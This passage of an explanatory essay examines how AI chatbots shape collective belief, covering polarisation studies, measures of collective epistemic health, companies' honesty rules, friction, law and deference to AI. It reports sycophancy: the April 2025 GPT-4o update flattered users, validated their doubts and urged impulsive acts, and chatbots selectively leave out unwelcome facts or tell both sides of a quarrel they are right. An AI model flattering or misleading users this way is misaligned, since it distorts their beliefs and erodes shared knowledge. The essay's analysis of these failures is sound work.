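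Public debate may have become more polarized. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, left-leaning users wrote more left-leaning comments and right-leaning users wrote more right-leaning ones. The average shift was enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30 percent of their side. Comments also became markedly less hostile.

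Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. This softened arguments between opponents but strengthened agreement between allies, and the second effect was larger. Wang and colleagues used signs such as length and predictable wording to guess which comments involved AI. They also scored political slant by comparing comments with speeches in Congress, so some of the shift might only mean that ChatGPT made people sound more like politicians.

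Critics of the optimistic view also doubt that chatbots will stay moderate. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* argues that AI companies face the same commercial pressures that shaped social media. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which AI was nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs. That is a drawback for people with false beliefs, though it could be an advantage for people whom social media has led to doubt vaccines.

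Chatbots might also reduce hostility without changing anyone's view of the issues. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers gave a GPT-4.1 chatbot a party identity and a position on an issue the participant had chosen. As the title indicates, polarisation fell when the chatbot defied partisan expectations. Meeting an opponent who agrees with them on an issue such as immigration may improve people's relations with the other party more than statistics would, though the opponent in this study was a chatbot with an assigned party.

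### Facts, values and private life

No study has shown that chatbots have made a whole country's beliefs more or less alike. Researchers have measured how similar models' answers are, how often their errors coincide, and how opinions change after a single conversation. Private languages, lock-in and calmer politics are still predictions. The Reddit study comes closest to measuring a society, but it covers only one forum.

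On factual questions, the evidence suggests that AI conversations pull beliefs together. A chatbot may give everyone the same answer. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), bots with left-leaning or right-leaning personas gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline from one user to the next. Different products agree with each other less, as was the case with Grok and Perplexity on X, so each product's users may converge on its answers. The main risk with facts is that everyone shares the same mistake and has no reason to check it.

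On values and policy, the evidence that AI conversations pull beliefs together is about as strong as the evidence that they pull them apart. Models tend towards similar, moderate positions, but the views of people who talk to them have not become more alike, and the views of people who use them to write may be moving apart. A survey that followed the same people for several years could show whether opinions spread out more among heavy users than among others, if it also measured how far apart opinions were in each group at the start.

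Chatbots seem most likely to pull people's beliefs apart in personal matters, where a chatbot has only the user's account and tends to take the user's side. This may happen even when its advice to different people sounds alike. If two sisters ask the same chatbot about a disagreement over a wedding, it could tell each of them, in nearly identical words, that she was right to be hurt.

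## What could keep shared knowledge reliable?

If a chatbot tells each of two sisters that she was right to be hurt, both may rate their conversations highly, and nobody learns the answers conflict unless someone compares them. *Collective epistemic health* is how well a community as a whole finds truths, notices its errors and keeps enough common ground to argue. It can decline while each conversation looks fine to the person having it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes measuring collective epistemic health as an open problem.

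### Six things to measure

Researchers could start with six properties, most of which they can already track in some form.

| Property | How to track it | What the number can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Quiz the same people every few months on questions with known answers | Errors on questions nobody thought to ask |
| Calibrated confidence | Compare how sure people are with how often they are right | Ignorance, since someone who is 50 percent sure of everything can be well calibrated |
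| Independence of sources | Ask where beliefs came from, and count how often people share the same mistake | Beliefs whose origin people have forgotten |
| Diversity of inquiry | Count the explanations and methods that people are seriously pursuing | Quality, since ten bad ideas outnumber two good ones |
| Error correction | Time how long a false claim survives after its source retracts it | People who give up true beliefs just as quickly |
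| Common ground | Ask opponents to state each other's view and say what evidence would settle the matter | Mistakes that both sides share |

Calibration is the easiest of these to measure. If people say they are 90 percent sure of each of 1,000 quiz answers and 700 are right, they are overconfident by 20 points. Researchers could randomly assign people either a more agreeable or a less agreeable chatbot and repeat the quiz to see how much of the overconfidence comes from the chatbot's agreeableness.

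Some of the six can improve while others get worse. If a chatbot gives a whole country the same good advice about blood pressure, accuracy and common ground improve, but independence falls, and fewer people can notice when the advice goes out of date. Calibration can also conflict with diversity of inquiry, though less than it may seem. Researchers who all rightly judge an idea unlikely might all drop it, but a scientist can give an idea a 10 percent chance and still spend five years on it.

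Marchal and colleagues suggest testing AI systems before release in a simulated social network, for instance to see whether its members notice an attempt to delete the evidence of a historical event and repair the damage. They also suggest following real users over time. But simulated members may not behave like people, and a loss of reasoning skills in real users could take years to appear, while products change faster than that. A two-year study that began when GPT-4o launched in May 2024 would have outlasted the model's time in ChatGPT, which ended in February 2026 according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

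### How a flattering update got through

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and began rolling it back four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward for replies like those users had marked with a thumbs-up, along with memory changes and more recent data. Each change looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

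Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

OpenAI's guidelines already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025). *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published guidelines, uses the update as an example of the gap between guidelines and model behaviour.

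OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. These commitments address the failure in April, when the company gave popularity more weight than the concerns of people who noticed something wrong. But GPT-6 Astra's results in *FIGS* showed that they haven't removed the flattery.

### What the companies' rules say

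The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, instructs them not to lie (OpenAI, 2025). It treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a kind of lying. It also forbids a model to steer users towards the model's own agenda, for example by selective emphasis. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

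These rules don't fully cover a chatbot that picks true facts to please its user, because it follows the user's agenda rather than its own. If training on ratings has taught it to leave out unwelcome facts, it is also hard to say whether it does so deliberately.

The rules also differ in whether companies can override them. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can override the honesty rule by explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its bot to hide that it is built on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves of the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. No company can override the rule on "real-world ties", which forbids a relationship with the user that undermines their capacity or desire for relationships with other people.

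OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes firmer commitments about ChatGPT itself. OpenAI says it will never use its hidden instructions to intentionally compromise the chatbot's objectivity, and that it does not intend to optimise replies for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

Anthropic is stricter about cases like Fred's. Under its January 2026 constitution for Claude, a company may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being Claude. Anthropic also forbids Claude to tell white lies or intentionally create false impressions by framing true statements selectively. This rule comes closer to covering the truthful flatterer, but it leaves a similar gap because it applies only to intentional false impressions. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to support people's independent thinking, and accepts reliance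 on Claude that people would endorse if they thought about it.

Published rules show what a company is aiming for, and OpenAI says it does not claim that its models already follow its Model Spec. To track the gap between the rules and the models' behavior, it released the test suite described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones. The company is evaluating its own models, but outsiders can at least read the rules and dispute the results.

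### Who decides what is true?

Rules like these give a few companies a say in what more than a billion people hear. OpenAI wants its models to stay neutral on whether euthanasia should be legal but to say clearly that slavery is wrong. Most readers will agree with both choices, but someone at OpenAI still had to decide which questions call for neutrality.

Developers can help keep shared knowledge reliable by reducing sycophancy, which they can do without deciding who is right. For example, they can present a chatbot with each side of a quarrel and check whether its answers are consistent. They can also compare the chatbot's stated confidence with how often it was right on questions that have since been settled.

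Disputed facts are harder, because a chatbot has to favour some sources over others. Marchal and colleagues would settle for agreement on procedure. They want AI-powered knowledge systems to be transparent, accountable and open to revision, with no single owner. OpenAI makes the related argument that rules should be written down because people can object only to rules they can see. Both proposals make it easier to find out when a company has chosen badly, though neither makes the companies neutral. Finding bad choices probably matters more than neutrality for a community that will sometimes get things wrong.

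### Changing what the chatbot says

Training a chatbot to flatter less also makes its agreement stronger evidence that a claim is true. In the earlier example, a flattering chatbot's agreement raised confidence in a claim from 50 percent to only 54 percent. If training halved how often the chatbot agreed with false claims and changed nothing else, its agreement would raise confidence to about 70 percent.

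Anthropic roughly halved flattery in Claude Opus 4.7's relationship advice, so reductions this large seem possible. Training on realistic cases may also avoid the coldness that a blunt instruction produced in *FIGS*, though nobody has compared the two methods on the same test.

A chatbot can also volunteer evidence against what the user thinks, but this helps only if the strength of the objection depends on the facts. If it adds an objection to every reply, users can't tell good ideas from bad ones and will soon skip the objections. In the number puzzle, people did best with randomly chosen examples, not with examples chosen to contradict them. In a family quarrel, the chatbot has no outside evidence to offer, but it can ask what the user's sister would say.

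Some experimental evidence suggests that conversational AI can help people avoid errors by stating its uncertainty. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically reliable. Outside the laboratory, the benefit depends largely on whether a model hedges when it is likely to be wrong. Marchal and colleagues report that models tend to be overconfident and often misjudge the limits of their knowledge.

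Encouraging users to turn to other people is the remedy that best fits the models of delusional spirals, in which facts from an honest friend slowed or reversed the drift. In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user feels like cutting off all their friends. OpenAI approves of a reply that suggests telling the friends how they feel, and rejects one that invites the user to focus on "what you already have here with me". It also rejects brushing off a suicidal user by saying that the chatbot isn't a therapist and they should find one.

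A chatbot's suggestion to talk to a friend may do little if the user ignores it or the friend asks the same chatbot. A developer could include such suggestions for a random half of its users and ask everyone a week later whether they had discussed the matter with anyone.

### Would people just leave?

Users who dislike being challenged can switch to a chatbot that flatters them. Suppose 20 percent of the people who consult an ordinary chatbot come away with some false belief. Making the chatbot more candid would cut that rate to 10 percent among those who keep using it, but the rate would be 30 percent among those who switch to a flattering rival. If 30 percent of users switch, the overall rate is 16 percent, still lower than before. If more than half switch, the overall rate rises above the original 20 percent. The users who switch may also be the ones who most needed to be challenged.

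Nobody knows how many users would leave, because people like a chatbot that agrees with them but sometimes object to obvious flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* argues that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users, and a natural response is to offer several. If users can also choose how readily the chatbot agrees, they can turn off objections they need to hear. Letting them choose only the tone would be safer. Since warm wording made no reliable difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a developer should be able to keep the warm tone while making the chatbot less ready to agree.

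A chatbot that resists its users can also become paternalistic. Marchal and colleagues imagine someone who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. A full, sympathetic account might give the theory some legitimacy, but a lecture would patronize a curious adult. They propose that AI systems refuse a small set of requests, such as those for content that incites violence, and otherwise supply missing context and leave the user in control.

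On factual questions, it seems reasonable for a chatbot to say once that the evidence is against a theory and then explain what its supporters believe. It becomes paternalistic if it keeps returning to the point or withholds what the person asked for. Flattery is not especially respectful either, because someone who hears only the facts that suit them has less to choose from.

Personal decisions call for more restraint. In OpenAI's approved reply to a user who asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the chatbot says that only the user can decide, and asks when things began to change. This protects the user's independence. A friend who had watched the relationship for two years might reasonably say more, but the chatbot has good reason to hold back because it has only the user's account.

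### Slowing the conversation down

Designers can also change the screen around the chatbot's words by adding *friction*, which makes an action a little harder so that people think before they accept an answer. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose ingredients to swap to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People who had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or click to ask for it followed bad advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

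Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, recommend friction for a different reason. They describe a popular entomology teacher who plays the clarinet and has to teach a music history course after one summer of reading. His confidence and real reputation lead students to take him for an expert in a subject he barely knows. They argue that a chatbot can similarly acquire roles it hasn't earned, because people in conversation respond to it as an adviser or a therapist. By the same reasoning, someone who has spent the morning getting its help with a spreadsheet might trust its advice about her marriage that afternoon. A pause or a change of screen between the two could reduce how much of that trust carries over. That part is speculative, since their paper makes an argument without testing it.

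Visible sources would help people check an answer, but most people who use chatbots for news don't regularly open them. Marchal and colleagues suggest visually distinguishing claims that rest on a scientific consensus from those pieced together from blogs, which would save readers some of the checking. They also cite research in which people trusted a system too much simply because it gave an explanation, so links could have the same effect on readers who never open them. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, also call for varied sources, along with justifications and signs of uncertainty, to discourage unthinking deference, but like Marchal and colleagues, they offer no experiment.

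Limiting the length of sessions might protect sleep, and it would interrupt the build-up of text that draws a chatbot further into a user's story. A reminder to take a break does neither if the user dismisses it and carries on in the same conversation. A developer could instead have another copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation, assess the user's conclusion. The copy would share the first one's general errors, but its answer would not be shaped by, for example, fifty earlier messages about treacherous colleagues.

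### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest taking a break. People injured by a violation can sue. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a reminder at least every three hours for users of any age.

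Reminders that a chatbot is a machine are based on the assumption that people are safer when they keep this in mind. The evidence for this is thin, and most people who confide in a chatbot already know that it is a machine. Pollak and colleagues cite findings that knowing a message came from AI does not make it less persuasive, and that telling children a robot lacks human psychology reduced some kinds of trust in it but not how close they felt to it.

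Neither law deals with how readily chatbots agree with their users. A companion app could confirm a man's theory about his colleagues for three hours, remind him that it isn't human, and then continue confirming it. Lawmakers may have had good reason to avoid the subject, because a law against agreeing with false beliefs would require a court or an agency to decide which beliefs are false. They could instead require developers to publish the results of tests that present a chatbot with both sides of a quarrel.

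The rules on suicide are more concrete. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will provide public figures on something outsiders now learn about mostly from lawsuits and leaked logs, though the figures won't show whether the referrals helped.

### Treating AI systems like experts

People trust doctors and scientists partly because other experts check their work and punish dishonesty. Marchal and colleagues want similar arrangements for *epistemic agents*, AI systems that pursue knowledge with little supervision and change what people come to know.

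Suppose such a system advises a 60-year-old man on whether to take a daily aspirin. To show *competence*, it would need to pass tests set by medical experts, separate established facts from opinion, and track changes in official guidance. *Falsifiability* would require it to give him its evidence and state what new finding would reverse its advice. *Epistemic virtue* would require it to be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge, and be ready to revise its advice.

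The other parts of the proposal concern things outside the system itself. *Provenance* is a secure record of where the advice came from, including which system produced it and on whose authority. *Knowledge sanctuaries* are protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and similar bodies would maintain them as a reference.

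Falsifiability is the most attractive of these demands and the hardest to meet. Marchal and colleagues accept that a model's written reasoning can be plausible but not reflect how it reached the answer. A model's claim about which findings would change its advice is easier to check, because a tester can supply such a finding and see whether the advice changes.

Provenance records show who produced a claim but not whether it is true, and they could also help a government trace its critics. Sanctuaries would do the most to keep sources independent, since they would preserve sources that no chatbot has rewritten. A chatbot that had looked for the invented eye disease in a vetted medical collection would have found nothing. It would also find nothing about a real disease that doctors first described last month, or about knowledge that a community has never written down, so the choice of curators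 matters. Marchal and colleagues want communities to have a say in how AI systems represent what they know.

They also call for public records of significant model updates and of false outputs that a developer has withdrawn. This would speed up error correction, the property that today's chatbots seem to handle worst. A newspaper can print a correction for much the same readers who saw the mistake, but when a developer fixes a chatbot's bad advice about aspirin, the people who received it usually aren't told. A company that stores conversations could in principle find and notify them, as carmakers do in a recall, though many users might not like being searched for.

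The framework is an untested proposal, and its authors all work for Google, which sells the kind of system they describe. To their credit, they argue that the public, not developers alone, should set the standards.

### Teaching people to revise

Technical safeguards still leave people to decide what to believe. Pollak and colleagues propose a habit they call *philosophical corrigibility*, defined as clarity about the conditions under which one's beliefs are open to revision. The term comes from AI safety, where a corrigible system lets its operators correct it. A corrigible person holds beliefs firmly enough to act on them and can say what would count against them. Pollak and colleagues contrast this with refusing to rethink anything and with concluding that nothing can be known.

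They think everyone now needs this skill, not just specialists. They also think explaining how chatbots work is no substitute, because people respond socially to machines even when they understand them.

The cited evidence is that philosophy lessons improved schoolchildren's critical thinking and attainment, and that short training exercises made people less likely to believe online falsehoods. Neither involved long conversations with a sympathetic chatbot. In the "street epistemologist" experiment, reflection weakened ordinary beliefs too, so a useful programme would have to make people give up false beliefs faster than true ones.

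Shanahan is an employee and shareholder of Google's parent company, and Pollak and Morrin have received research funding from OpenAI. These ties don't count against the argument, but developers have an interest in remedies that change users' behavior instead of products. The people in most danger are also the least capable of corrigibility, because evidence does not shift a delusion. It would have to become a habit before a delusion forms. Before opening the chatbot, a person could, for example, write down what would change their mind.

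### Should people defer to a better judge?

If a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time on some kind of question and a friend is right 70 percent of the time, it seems unreasonable to trust the friend over the chatbot. Hardwig's argument for trusting experts applies here too, provided that the 90 percent was measured on similar questions. A chatbot's record on medical exams, for example, is little evidence of how well it can judge who was rude at a wedding.

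Relying on a chatbot can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose 101 people each judge a yes-or-no question independently and are right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is then almost never wrong. If they all instead adopt the answer of a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is wrong one time in ten because they all make the same mistakes.

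This assumes people's errors are independent, but they rarely are, so the real loss would be smaller. There would be no loss on questions where most people do worse than chance. For example, if each person is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, so everyone would do better to follow the chatbot.

Where people have something to contribute, they can form their own view before consulting the chatbot. They can then act on the better answer and still report their first one to the group. A jury, a hospital team or a polling company could collect those first answers before anyone used a chatbot. This helps only as long as people keep up the skill of working things out for themselves. If they stop practising it, their first answers may get closer to guesses, and the group will have no good way to tell when the chatbot is wrong.
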